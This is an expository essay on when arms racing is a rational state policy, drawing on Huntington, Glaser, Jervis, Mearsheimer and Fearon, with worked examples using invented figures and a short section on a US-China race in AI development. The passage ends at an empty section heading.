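# When arms racing is a rational policy, and what that implies for AI

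## What an arms race is and what states hope to gain from one

In an arms race, two or more rival states add to or improve their weapons largely in response to one another. Britain and Germany raced in battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced in nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In everyday use, the term implies that both sides pay, neither becomes safer, and the weapons may help cause the war that each government hoped to avoid.

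Some political scientists think arms racing can be the right policy for a state, under conditions that they try to specify. Charles Glaser, whose work is central to this approach, wrote in the university magazine GW Research (2011) that arms races are usually dangerous and often go together with war. He argued that racing can still be a state's best option, because its surroundings may make not racing even more dangerous. If he is right, a race that ends badly was not necessarily a mistake, and a state may sometimes err by deciding not to arm.

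### Races and ordinary modernisation

*Arms Races* (1958), by the political scientist Huntington, defines an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, which grows out of conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Governments may also buy weapons for reasons that are not competitive, such as supporting an industry, reducing unemployment, or having a force they believe they need whatever anyone else owns. Huntington excluded the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s because it apparently had nothing to do with any other power.

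A military buildup can feed an arms race only if the government sets its target relative to a rival's forces. Britain, for example, sized its battleship fleet by its rivals' fleets, but sized its cruiser force by the needs of a scattered empire. At least two governments must set relative targets, because if one sticks to a fixed number, the other adds whatever margin it wants and stops. The forces must also be able to fight each other, so a state with only an army cannot race a state with only a navy. They need not be alike, though, since one state can build bombers against another's air defences, or submarines against its destroyers.

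Governments also have to estimate the other side's forces, and their estimates are often wrong. In 1914 Germany and France were each responding to an advantage that the other did not have. The Germans believed that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed that the German army was ahead by 134,000.

In *Understanding the Arms Race*, the strategist Gray (1982) doubted that the concept of an arms race was much use. He argued that states that think they may have to fight each other naturally try to keep a favourable balance of forces, and that it is hard to say how a "race" differs from this ordinary prudence. His evidence came from Soviet planning. Moscow built weapons on the same five-year cycle as the rest of its economy, and it responded much more to the overall level of American defence spending than to particular American weapons. This is a fair objection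 to the view that rivals answer each other's weapons one by one, but it does not show that arms races do not exist. Gray granted in the same paper that there was a race, in which the United States had been jogging while the Soviet Union ran. Racing and modernising differ only in degree, but a workable test is whether a state would have bought these weapons, at this pace, if its rival had not been arming.

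### Prelude to war or substitute for it

Huntington wanted to know when arms races lead to war and when they take its place. He listed thirteen, beginning with the Anglo-French naval rivalry of 1840. Twelve were over by the time he wrote, and five of those had ended in war. The other seven ended in an agreement or died down when one side stopped trying to change the balance. All five wars were part of one of the two world wars, so the list contains far less independent evidence than the number of cases suggests.

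He thought the danger of war was greatest at the start of an arms race. One state, the challenger, increases its forces to change the existing balance. If the other side responds promptly, by arming or finding allies, the two tend to settle into predictable increases. The danger is that the challenged state will strike before the balance shifts, or do nothing for years and then rush to catch up. A late response gives the challenger a reason to use its advantage before it disappears.

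Huntington's editors at the Federation of American Scientists, who reprinted the essay in 1987, found some support for this in his list. The races that ended in war had lasted about five years on average, and those that petered out had lasted about twenty. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because war cuts short the races it ends. The dating is also disputed. *The Urge to Compete* (Gray, 1974) reports the political scientist John Mueller's objection that Huntington ended the Anglo-German naval race in 1912, which made it a long race with a peaceful ending. If the race ran until 1914, it ended in war.

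Huntington's other distinction, between races in numbers and races in quality, has lasted better. In a quantitative race each side builds more of what it already has, as France and Germany did with their armies after 1871. A German law of 1880 added 25,000 men, citing military reforms abroad, and Germany added another 20,000 after France reorganised its army in 1889. Every step takes men and money out of civilian life. Governments have to keep the public alarmed so that it keeps paying, and Huntington thought this could go on until continuing looked worse than risking war. Such a race also tends to produce a clear winner, because a state that falls well behind in numbers rarely recovers.

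In a qualitative race the two sides replace old weapons with better ones. Britain had far more sailing warships than France in the 1850s, but France concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam-powered ships of the line. France then moved first to ironclads and stayed level or ahead until 1865. In 1866 Britain had nineteen ironclads to France's thirteen. Each new type of ship erased much of the lead Britain had built up in older ones, so Huntington expected such races to push rivals towards equality. They can also cost less, since the new weapons replace the old. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads replaced wooden ships. Huntington concluded that a qualitative race might be a "most desirable form of competition" between the United States and the Soviet Union, at least compared with the wars it might replace.

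That conclusion depends on rivals making the same advances at roughly the same time. Huntington believed they nearly always would, because separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer. He pointed out that the Soviet hydrogen bomb came only ten months after the American one. He also assumed that new weapons take years to produce in quantity, which gives the follower time to start its own programme before the leader can exploit its head start. His argument would not hold where a lead could be decisive within months. His editors in 1987 worried instead that missiles that leave very little warning time could cause a war nobody wanted, even if the two arsenals were equal.

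### What a buildup is for

Huntington wrote that governments build up arms in the hope of averting war, or of winning it if it comes. The same weapon may serve one of these aims much better than the other. A state deters an attack when it persuades a potential attacker that the losses would outweigh the gains, and its weapons can do this without being fired. If the attack comes anyway, weapons defend the state by stopping it or limiting the damage. A nuclear missile aimed at an enemy's cities may deter an attack very well but cannot stop one, while a line of fortifications can do both.

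A state may also arm with no particular attack in mind, to keep a balance of power. A rival that grows much stronger may later be able to dictate terms, so the state tries to prevent a large gap. Allies can also restore a balance, and Huntington thinks diplomacy is generally the better answer when it is available. Arms matter most when two powers of similar strength face each other and no third power is free to join the weaker side. A state can also rely on its own arms more than on an ally's promise of help.

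Finally, a state can use superior force to coerce others, which means getting concessions by threat. It hopes to gain what a victory would bring without fighting. Coercion and defence are hard to separate, because forces bought to protect one state's trade or territory can often threaten another's.

Some motives have little to do with the rival's forces. In a 1974 article, Gray stresses that different people inside a state want different things from the same programme. He quotes Jerome Wiesner, an American science adviser, who said that each superpower was "running an arms race with itself", as services and agencies competed for money and used the adversary to justify their claims. Prestige is another motive, but a fleet built for prestige looks much like one built for fighting, and other states do not treat it as harmless. Britain accepted in the early 1900s that Germany had no immediate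 intention of attacking, and it thought the same of the United States after 1918. It still saw their bids for naval power as signs of a wider wish to expand, which could become a serious threat.

### The security dilemma

British unease also had a structural cause, the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes others less secure. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) centres on this problem. A householder can usually bar the windows without threatening anyone, but a navy able to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. British ministers saw the German fleet as a weapon that could open the way to an invasion, and their own as a shield, since no naval victory would bring them closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain,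 but German colonies and merchant ships had long been at Britain's mercy in any quarrel, whatever Britain intended.

How a state should respond to a rival depends heavily on what the rival wants. Glaser sorts states into two types. A security seeker wants to keep what it has and would not expand if it felt safe, while a greedy state wants to expand even when it is secure. The usual advice for dealing with a greedy state, as Glaser (2024) summarizes it in *Fear Factor*, is to deter it by strengthening one's forces and communicating resolve. An insecure state is harder to deal with, because the measures that would deter an aggressor may frighten it into arming further. The two can be difficult to tell apart, since a frightened state buys weapons too. However, governments usually know something about a rival's motives. Glaser's example, reported by GW Research, is that the United States worried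 far more about the prospect of an Iranian bomb than about the nuclear arsenal Britain already had.

### Two traditional views and a third question

These two views of the rival lead to two old answers about whether to arm. One is the Latin maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war, since arms prevent an attack by increasing the losses the attacker would suffer. The other is that arms cause war, because each side's preparations frighten the other into arming further until a crisis leads to fighting. During the Cold War, much of the American quarrel about weapons was about Soviet motives. Hawks thought the Soviet Union was expansionist and wanted to outbuild it, while doves thought it was mainly afraid and wanted to reassure it.

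Scholars who tested the two views on large sets of cases disagreed about how to measure a race, and their results were mixed. Gray raised a deeper problem in 1982. States arm against the enemies they expect to fight, so arms races and wars would occur together even if the races did not cause the wars. In his earlier article he went further, saying that a race ending in war "proves nothing", except possibly that the competitors were wise to improve their forces beforehand.

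Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, calls a buildup rational if it is the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests, even if war follows. If another policy would have served the state better, he calls the buildup suboptimal. Applying this test means comparing the buildup with every serious alternative, which governments do not always do. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage; if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off; if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up where it began. The memorandum recommended building but left out the case in which neither country built.

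### Why the question now reaches AI

A state races in artificial intelligence (AI) when it speeds up development or deployment because of a rival and sacrifices other aims, such as caution, to do so. The two leading powers describe their competition very differently. On 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", the term his administration prefers for AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold his country back in its race with China, according to AFP's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. Chinese officials avoid the language of racing. The country's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said on 23 October that the two countries had both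 the capability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI jointly, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Such statements are poor evidence of what either government is doing. In the races Huntington studied, states usually called for restraint in terms that suited them. The leader offered to freeze forces at the existing ratio, and the follower appealed to equality or to the evil of large armaments. The American position in 2026 does not fit that pattern, because the United States claims the lead but objects to international limits.

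## Glaser's test: whether a buildup is the best option a state has

Glaser developed his test for buildups in a 2000 review article and in the 2004 article on rational and suboptimal arming. He later built it into a general theory of when states should compete or cooperate. In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), he argues that the choice should depend on the state's motives, material facts such as its power, and what it knows about its rivals.

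### Motives, means and information

Glaser assumes that no authority stands above states to enforce agreements or stop them from using force. He also treats each state as a single rational actor with one national interest. In his GW Research article he admits that this "clearly is not accurate", but he keeps the assumption because it lets him work out how a sensible government would respond to the outside world. Kydd, in *International Relations Theory*, a textbook on game theory, similarly calls the assumption of rational states "clearly false, as a descriptive matter", but thinks it may be close enough in some contexts.

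Glaser judges a buildup by how well it serves the state's own aims. A security seeker should stop once more weapons would not make it safer, while a greedy state may have reason to continue.

The obvious material fact is power, the resources a state can turn into military forces. The stronger state is more likely to win an arms race and, once both have armed, a war. Glaser thinks it is a grave mistake to consider only power, because attacking is sometimes much harder than defending. An ocean between two states makes attack difficult, and nuclear weapons let a poor state punish a rich one. When defending is that much easier, a state can protect itself without matching its rival, so falling behind is not in itself a reason to race.

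Information mostly means what the state knows about its rival's motives. If the rival probably wants only security, an offer to cooperate is less risky because the rival is likely to reciprocate. If the rival is probably greedy, the same offer may only give it time to arm. In 2011 Glaser saw Americans dividing over China's motives, as hawks and doves had divided over Soviet motives in the Cold War.

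Glaser argues that a security seeker's best strategy is sometimes competition, and even war, but that in other conditions it can cooperate and be very secure. He agrees with standard realists that there is no world government, but rejects their conclusion that this always pushes great powers into intense competition.

### Rational and suboptimal races

Glaser treats any war that a rational buildup might provoke as part of the state's best policy. A state that expects to be attacked sooner or later may reasonably prefer a higher risk of a war it would probably win to a lower risk of one it would probably lose. Suboptimal buildups make war more likely than it needed to be, and these are the races that Glaser calls dangerous.

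In 2000 Glaser used this distinction to reorganise the study of what causes arms races. Scholars usually separated external causes from internal ones, and by external causes they mostly meant threats from other states. Glaser widened external causes to include everything that would lead a rational state to arm, such as an invention that makes its existing fleet obsolete, even if no rival has become more hostile. He defined internal causes as the factors inside a state that lead it to adopt a suboptimal policy.

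Lobbying alone therefore does not give a race internal causes. If an admiral lobbies for new ships to advance his career, and the country happens to need them, the race has external causes on Glaser's definition. When Wiesner said that each superpower was racing with itself, he was describing an internal cause only if the weapons went beyond what the country needed. To apply the distinction, an analyst has to work out the right policy before asking who caused the country to depart from it.

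Glaser does not try to explain why some states let domestic interests distort their policy more than others do. *Realists as Idealists* (Mearsheimer 2011) summarizes an explanation from the political scientist Jack Snyder, who blames political systems in which powerful interest groups trade support for one another's projects. Snyder expects democracies, and oligarchies with a united leadership, to behave more sensibly.

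Glaser claims in the 2000 article that an arms race has "no consequences of its own" when it is a state's best option. If every other policy would have left the state worse off, he reasons, it is a mistake to blame the race for what came afterwards. On his account, the harm that people usually attribute to arms races comes from races that were not a state's best option.

This may be one reason why statistical work on arms races and wars has given mixed results. Researchers who count how many races ended in war group both kinds together. To separate them, they would have to judge whether each state should have raced, and Glaser complained in 2000 that nobody had a full theory for doing that. He thought defensive realism was starting to provide one. Realists hold that power and the lack of any government above states largely determine how countries behave. Defensive realists, including Glaser,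 add that this situation usually rewards restraint.

States that do not arm have to meet the same standard. In a German-language review of the 2004 article, Thomas Pankratz emphasizes that a state risks its own security if it does nothing when its situation calls for a buildup. Like overbuilding, holding back can have domestic causes, such as voters' dislike of taxes or a governing party's promise of peace.

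### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a state's rival is arming, and that the state would lose 100 units of whatever it values if the rival defeated it. If the state does nothing, it faces a 10% chance of defeat over the next decade, so its expected loss is 10 units (10% of 100). A buildup would cost 2 units. The rival would match it, but the new weapons help defenders more than attackers, so the chance of defeat would still fall to 5%. The state would then expect to lose 5 units through defeat and would spend 2 on weapons, 7 in all. The buildup is rational because this total is less than the 10 units the state would expect to lose by doing nothing.

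Now suppose that the two states could agree to stop and check on each other, and that the chance of defeat under the agreement would be 1%. The expected loss under the agreement would be 1. The buildup is as effective as before, but it is now suboptimal, because a state that chooses it does worse by 6 than it would under the agreement.

| Policy (invented figures) | Chance of defeat | Expected loss from defeat | Cost of weapons | Total |
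|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing while the rival arms | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Arm, and the rival matches | 5% | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Both hold back under an agreement | 1% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two officials who agree on everything about the weapon could still disagree about building it if only one of them thinks a workable arms control agreement is available.

The state also has to decide how much to build. Spending another 2 to cut the chance of defeat from 5% to 4% would reduce its expected loss by only 1, so it should stop after the first buildup. In general, a buildup beats doing nothing if it cuts the chance of defeat by more than its price divided by the loss from defeat, which is 2 percentage points in this example.

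Most agreements are riskier than this one. Suppose there is a probability *g* that the rival is a greedy state that would sign and then build in secret, leaving the trusting state with a 25% chance of defeat. The expected loss from signing is then 25*g* + (1 − *g*), compared with 7 from arming, so signing is better if *g* is below 25%. A government that puts *g* at 10% expects to lose 3.4 by signing and should sign, while one that puts *g* at 40% expects to lose 10.6 and should arm. The material facts are the same in both cases, which illustrates Glaser's point that information can matter as much as material facts.

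The same figures can show that a rational buildup might make war more likely. Suppose the original 10% chance of defeat came from a 20% chance of war, with the state losing half the time. After the buildup the rival is more nervous and the chance of war rises to 25%, but the state would lose only one war in five, which gives the 5% used above. These figures leave out the cost of a war the state does not lose. If that cost is *w*, the expected cost is 10 + 0.1*w* for doing nothing and 7 + 0.2*w* for arming, so arming is better only if *w* is below 30. In a nuclear war, the winner might suffer nearly as much as the loser. In that case *w* would be close to 100 and the buildup would be a mistake.

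### Good for one state, for both, or for the world

A buildup is rational if it is the best option for the state that chooses it. People often misread the term as meaning that the arms race is good for both rivals, or even for the world.

If both states in the example have the same figures, and neither can check whether the other has kept a promise to stop, each arms, because losing 7 is better than losing 10. Both end up losing 7 when they could have lost only 1, although neither has made an error. They arm out of fear that the other will, not out of ambition, since a state that built alone would spend 2 on weapons, which is already more than the 1 it expects to lose if both hold back.

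A greedy state builds up its arms to harm its rival. A government that raises an army large enough to conquer its neighbour can pass Glaser's test, because he asks whether the policy serves the state's aims. Calling a policy rational does not mean approving of those aims.

A race can benefit both rivals and still be bad for everyone else. For example, two states might replace vulnerable missiles with ones that would survive an attack, cutting each one's expected loss from 10 to 7. If the new missiles bring a 1% chance of an accident that would cause the rest of the world a loss of 1,000, the rivals gain 6 between them and the other countries lose an average of 10, without having had any say. Conversely, a state may spend more on defence than it should and give its neighbours free protection.

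Huntington called a qualitative arms race a desirable form of competition compared with war, but he was considering what was good for both rivals, and perhaps for the world. One could agree with him and still think a particular government was foolish to join such a race.

### Whether the test can excuse anything

The inputs to Glaser's test leave a lot of room for argument. A government defending a past buildup can say that its rival looked greedy, that attack seemed easy, or that nobody was offering an agreement, and it will usually find some document to support each claim. But Glaser has not applied the test leniently. His 2004 article covers great-power buildups from the German navy of 1898 to the American nuclear arsenal of the Cold War, and Pankratz notes with surprise that it finds nearly all the states harmed their own security by arming.

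That shows Glaser is strict. Mearsheimer, who thinks great powers have good reason to keep seeking more power, reads the same history differently. Where defensive realists see recklessness, he often sees sensible calculation, though some states miscalculated and ended up worse off. He also disputes two of the inputs to Glaser's test. He does not think the offence-defence balance, the relative cost of attacking and defending, is a useful concept, and he does not believe states can meaningfully signal their intentions to each other. Anyone who drops both ideas will find few cases in which a state could safely have held back.

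People with different views of international politics can apply the test and still reach different verdicts, but it helps them find out what they disagree about, which the old debate over whether arms cause war or prevent it could not do. The test would also be harder to abuse if governments wrote down their estimates of the danger under each policy before they started building, because critics could then check those estimates later.

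### What a state could have known

Governments rarely have figures like those in the example. France and Germany misjudged even the size of each other's armies in 1914, and a rival's motives are harder to estimate than its army. Glaser allows for this by treating the state's uncertainty as part of its situation. The government needs an estimate good enough to rank its options, and sometimes a rough one will do. In the example, it only has to know whether the chance that its rival is greedy is above or below one in four. An estimate of 5% to 15% is precise enough to settle that, but one of 10% to 50% is not.

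Officials in that position tend to plan for the worst, but a state that always arms to be safe loses 6 each time it meets a rival that would have kept the agreement.

Judging past decisions raises a different problem, because the historian knows how things turned out. In the example, a state that arms still loses one time in twenty and a state that does nothing avoids loss nine times in ten, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision was right. Glaser writes that three buildups he considers flawed reduced the states' security, and that available alternatives would have served them better. The drop in security proves little by itself, because the judgment depends on whether those alternatives were actually available and whether the governments had reason at the time to think them better.

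Judging whether a buildup was a state's best option always involves a counterfactual, a reasoned guess about what would have happened if the state had not armed. Glaser accepts this openly, and the title of the book's chapter on arms races refers to testing the theory "with Counterfactuals". A historian has to set aside what the rival's cabinet papers reveal, unless the government could have learned it in some other way. But a government's ignorance is not always an excuse. The Seistan railway memorandum needed no secret information to consider the option of neither side building.

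### Effects that outlast the race

The claim that a rational race has no consequences of its own looks wrong on its face, since any race costs money and leaves weapons behind. A buildup can also convince a security-seeking rival that it faces an aggressor, or strengthen hard-liners in the rival's government against colleagues who would have settled. The rival's reaction does not depend on whether the first state had good reasons for building.

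Glaser's framework can include such effects, because a state choosing its best policy ought to count them before it chooses. Suppose the race in the example leaves behind a hostility that adds 4 to the state's losses over the following decade. Arming then brings a loss of 11, against 10 for doing nothing, so the buildup was suboptimal from the start. But if a harmful consequence means harm beyond what the best alternative would have brought, then the best policy has none almost by definition. That is a reasonable way to assign blame for a war, but it does not help anyone predict what a race will do. It also requires planners to see far ahead, since weapons programmes run for years and bad relations can last for generations. Planners are probably most likely to leave out the effect on later relations.

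The claim is also awkward when applied to both sides of a race. If lobbying leads one government to arm without need, its rival may have to respond, and Glaser would call that response rational and its causes external. The race still does damage that better policy in the first country would have prevented. It is therefore safer to apply his terms to a single state's decision than to an entire race.

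### Rational states among reckless ones

In his review of the 2010 book, Mearsheimer sets aside his doubts about the inputs and asks what use the theory would be if it were correct. He quotes Glaser's description of it as a theory of "what states should do to achieve their goals" and complains that it does not explain how governments might start to behave that way. Glaser himself finds that great powers have often been reckless, and Mearsheimer takes this as a sign that they will remain so, whatever scholars advise.

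Mearsheimer's more damaging point is that Glaser's prescriptions are for a state "facing a rational adversary", but the first governments to follow them would be living among states that are not rational. A reckless state may start a war that a calculating one would avoid, so threats of retaliation work less well against it. Allies may arrive late or behave foolishly. Mearsheimer concludes that a sensible state in such a world should try to be much stronger than any other, take risks to stay that way, and seriously consider preventive war against a rising power.

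Mearsheimer concedes that this could backfire, because reckless states would feel more threatened and might respond more aggressively. That weakens his advice considerably, since a state must still compare the protection it gains by arming with the danger it adds, which is Glaser's comparison with one more input. In the invented example, a rival prone to misjudgement might attack a restrained state even under a good agreement. If that raised the chance of defeat under the agreement from 1% to 8%, arming, with a 7% chance of defeat, would become the better policy. If arming also provoked the rival enough to raise that 7% to 9%, restraint would be better again. Mearsheimer is right that a state cannot assume its rival will calculate sensibly, but it does not follow that the state should usually try to dominate.

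The complaint that governments do not follow the theory matters less if the theory is used to judge policy than if it is used to predict it. Mearsheimer himself says the theory supplies a rational baseline for assessing how states should think about their choices, and anyone judging whether a buildup was wise needs a baseline. But Glaser told GW Research that the theory was also meant to help explain the past, and the long list of suboptimal races is a problem for that claim. Copeland (2011) considered the book a good extension of Glaser's earlier work, but also raised arguments, starting from rationalist premises, that might undercut the theory's generality and empirical value. Glaser replied to his reviewers in the same issue of *Security Studies*, in *Defending RTIP Without Offending Unnecessarily* (RTIP is the book's initials).

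Pankratz had a more practical doubt about drawing lessons from past races. The cases in the 2004 article are contests between broadly similar great powers, and he saw no such symmetry in the world of 2004. He wondered whether the large American buildup of that time was itself suboptimal, since the United States had no equal opponent to justify it. He also found nothing in the article about how small or middle powers should act. That gap remains, but a contest between the United States and China is much closer to the cases Glaser studied than anything Pankratz could see in 2004.

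## Military conditions that favour building up

To apply Glaser's test, a state has to estimate how much safer more weapons would make it, which depends heavily on how hard it is to attack. In his 1978 article, Jervis organised this problem around two variables. The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to take territory or destroy forces compared with protecting them. Offence-defence differentiation is whether the forces a state needs for defence look different from those used for attack.

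### Attack, defence and weapons that do both

Jervis split the offence-defence balance into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. He thought the first mattered most for arms races and the second for crises.

Suppose 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of attacking forces. If a rival adds $100 million, the state can restore its safety with $50 million. The rival may then want another $25 million, and the state another $12.5 million. The additions shrink, and the two stop after spending about $200 million between them. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20 instead, the additions grow from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million, and so on until one side runs out of money or decides to fight.

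Differentiation matters because a state that can buy purely defensive forces, such as a line of forts, can protect itself without making its rival less safe. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours used, which would have slowed an invading army but also a Russian army advancing abroad. A state that can defend itself this way can also wait to arm, because its rival would need time to build attacking forces. Few weapons are so easy to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack, and Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield. Jervis argued that people can still often judge whether a weapon is more useful for attack or defence.

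A security-seeking state may still want offensive weapons when it could buy defensive ones. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) lists four reasons. Offensive weapons may be so much cheaper that the state cannot afford to rely on defence, it may have promised to protect allies, it may need to retake ground lost early in a war, or the threat of a counter-attack may help to deter an attack.

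The two variables give four combinations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces for attack and defence look alike** | Security seekers buy the same weapons as aggressors. Arms races are likely, and so are first strikes in a crisis. | A buildup alarms the rival, but the rival can offset it cheaply. Races are slow or stop. |
| **Forces for attack and defence look different** | A state can arm without threatening others, but at a high price. It has to watch for signs that a rival is preparing to attack. | A state can buy defences alone and has little reason to race. |

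Jervis thought most periods of history came closest to the case in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike. If he is right, moderate arming has usually been enough for a state that only wanted to keep what it had.

### Offence, decline and new technology

According to summaries of Glaser's 2004 article, a buildup can be a security-seeking state's best option when attack is easier than defence, when a declining state faces a rising one, or when a new technology makes the leading state's existing weapons obsolete.

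When attack is easy, a small shortfall in arms can mean defeat. Jervis adds that people expect wars in such periods to be short, so even a rich country cannot count on its factories to close the gap once the fighting starts. It also cannot wait for clear evidence that its rival is building up. Arming early may frighten the rival into arming too and leave both sides roughly where they were, but falling behind would be worse.

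A declining state has a different problem, because its rival will later be able to build faster than it can. Suppose it adds 10 units of weapons a year, while its rival adds 5 a year for the first ten years and 20 a year after that. The declining state leads by 100 to 50 after ten years and trails by 200 to 250 after twenty. If an attacker needs 1.2 times the defender's forces to win, the declining state is in danger from about year 19. Doubling its output during the first decade would delay this until about year 34. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, the state is never in danger, because the rival's total never reaches twice its own. Decline is therefore a much stronger reason to race when an attacker needs only a small advantage to win. The example assumes that the rival would not speed up in response, which is optimistic. A government that saw its position this way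 might also be tempted to attack while it was still ahead.

New technology can erase much of a leading state's advantage, as steam power and ironclads did to Britain's in the 1850s and 1860s. Britain faced the problem again after 1906, when its own new battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, outclassed its older fleet as well as Germany's. The leader might prefer that nobody built the new ship, but if its rival can build one, the leader has to build too. If the rival could not have built one soon without the leader's example, however, the leader has given up its own advantage by building first.

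### Whether a state can keep up

All of these reasons assume that the state can afford the race. A state can hold its position if its defence budget is at least its rival's spending on attacking forces multiplied by the cost of offsetting each dollar, which is the quantity Jervis asks about. If 50 cents offsets a dollar, a country half as rich as its rival can keep up by spending the same share of its income on defence as the rival spends on attacking forces. If it takes $1.20, the country would need to be 20% richer than its rival or spend a larger share of its income.

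A poorer state that starts early can still gain a lead, but the lead may not last. German military spending rose from 1% of national product in 1933 to 20% by 1938, and many German cities were rationing butter and meat by 1935, according to Bressler, Trager and Dafoe in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. The other powers responded with greater resources and more slack in their economies, and in 1939 Hitler accepted that time had turned against him and chose to risk war, according to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* A security seeker in that position would have had even less reason to start building up, because it would have provoked richer rivals without wanting to use its temporary lead.

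### How many missiles are enough

Jervis treated a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage, as the equivalent of a strong defence. Neither side can protect its cities from nuclear weapons, but attacking makes no sense if the victim can destroy the attacker in return. Whether building more missiles helps a state get a secure second strike depends on how many enemy missiles each missile can destroy.

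The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito developed models of this problem, and a simplified version needs only three numbers. Each side has *M* missiles, each attacking missile destroys *f* of the other side's missiles on average, and 100 survivors are enough to deter. If one side fires everything it has, it destroys *fM* missiles, so deterrence at equal numbers requires

*M*(1 − *f*) ≥ 100.

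If *f* is 0.5, each side needs 200 missiles. With only 100 each, an attack would leave the victim with 50, too few to deter, so building up to 200 makes both sides safer. An agreement to freeze at 100 would leave both vulnerable. The race would also end on its own. If one side went on to 300, the other would need 250 (100 plus half of 300), and the first side would then need only 225, which it already has.

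If a missile carries several accurate warheads, *f* can be greater than 1. With an *f* of 1.5, 200 missiles could destroy 300, so if each side had 200, either could destroy all of the other's. The same is true at any other equal level. Unequal numbers can't make both sides secure either. A state facing 200 missiles would need 400 to have 100 left after an attack, its rival would then need 700, and the state would have to reply with 1,150. In a crisis, either side could disarm the other by firing first, so each would be under pressure to do so.

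The solution is to make *f* smaller. Stronger silos reduce it somewhat, and Jervis thought that putting missiles on submarines reduced it almost to zero, because one side's submarine missiles are of little use for finding and destroying the other's. With *f* close to zero, 100 missiles would be enough however many the rival built, as long as submarines stayed hard to find.

The arithmetic leaves out much, including missiles that miss or aim at the same silo. People also disagreed about whether a fixed number of surviving missiles is enough. Jervis discussed two arguments that superior numbers matter even when both sides could retaliate. One was that other countries might see a failure to match the Soviet Union as American weakness, and the other was that the side with more missiles might win a slow exchange of limited strikes. He answered that foreign opinion about the nuclear balance came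 largely from the American debate, so American leaders could influence it. He also thought no state would start limited strikes unless it was confident that its opponent would follow the same rules. If he was wrong, there was more reason to keep building than the formula suggests.

### Building until neither side can break out

The missile formula gives a level at which both states are safe, but it does not show how they would get there or what would happen if one of them paused on the way. The political scientist Fearon tried to model this in a draft paper, *Arming and Arms Races* (2011). In each period, two states decide whether to build a unit of weapons. Each then sees whether the other has built and decides whether to attack. Weapons accumulate from one period to the next.

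In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many weapons as the defender. Two equal states keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other adds none. If each has *a* units, this happens when *a* + 1 is less than *ma*, so they stop at the smallest whole number greater than 1/(*m* − 1).

If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage to win, two rival states stop building at one unit each. If it needs 1.5 to one, the states stop at three each. At two each, a state that built one more would have three against two and could win, but at three each it would have only four against three. If an advantage of 1.1 to one is enough, they stop at eleven each, and if any advantage is enough, they never stop.

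A state that fails to build during this race will be attacked or coerced. When the states stop at three units, Fearon finds that war or coercion is highly likely if one side leads by one unit to none or by two to one, but a lead of three to two brings only a small risk. This fits Huntington's observation that the early stages are the most dangerous, although Fearon reaches it by different reasoning.

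States may also prefer war to an arms race. Fearon shows this in a second version of his model, where a larger force improves the odds of winning gradually. Peace requires both sides to pay for weapons until they reach the stable level, while a war costs something but frees the winner from arming. In one of his examples, a unit of weapons costs half a period's income, and winning a war adds 80% to the victor's income from then on. By his formulas, racing to the stable level of three units each is worth about 0.865 of a period's income on average, and building once and then fighting is worth 0.86, so states narrowly prefer to race. When he makes superior numbers more decisive, the stable level rises to six units, racing is worth only about 0.77, and states that start with no weapons fight. A government that thinks it could win a long race should therefore consider whether the prospect of that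 race might push its rival into war now.

The results change when the states are unequal. If a greedy state faces a security seeker, the security seeker usually builds more because it needs to deter an attack, while the greedy state has little reason to pay for an army it could not use. In five sets of numbers that Fearon tried, between 97% and 99% of these races ended peacefully once the security seeker had built one unit and the greedy state none. If one state builds faster than the other, equal effort does not close the gap. A large enough advantage leads the stronger state to attack at the start, so racing may be useless for the weaker one.

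Fearon's model also casts doubt on the idea that rivals could simply agree to build less. Analysts often treat arms races as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither race. In the repeated game, a cheated state can punish the cheat by arming in the next round, but in Fearon's model it may have been conquered before then. No arms level below the lowest stable one can last, so negotiators have no lower level to agree on. Better monitoring could help, because it gives a rival less time to build unnoticed and so lowers the level at which both can stop. Fearon's results depend on weapons costing nothing to maintain, and he expects that with high enough upkeep no stable level would exist.

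In some kinds of conflict, the balance between attack and defence may change as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. They found that extra investment favours the attacker when both sides are spending little and the defender when they are spending a lot. At low levels, the defender leaves many gaps, and a larger attacking force can find and use more of them. If this is right, a half-finished buildup could leave both rivals less safe than they would be with either small or large forces.

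### When a stronger offence may be better

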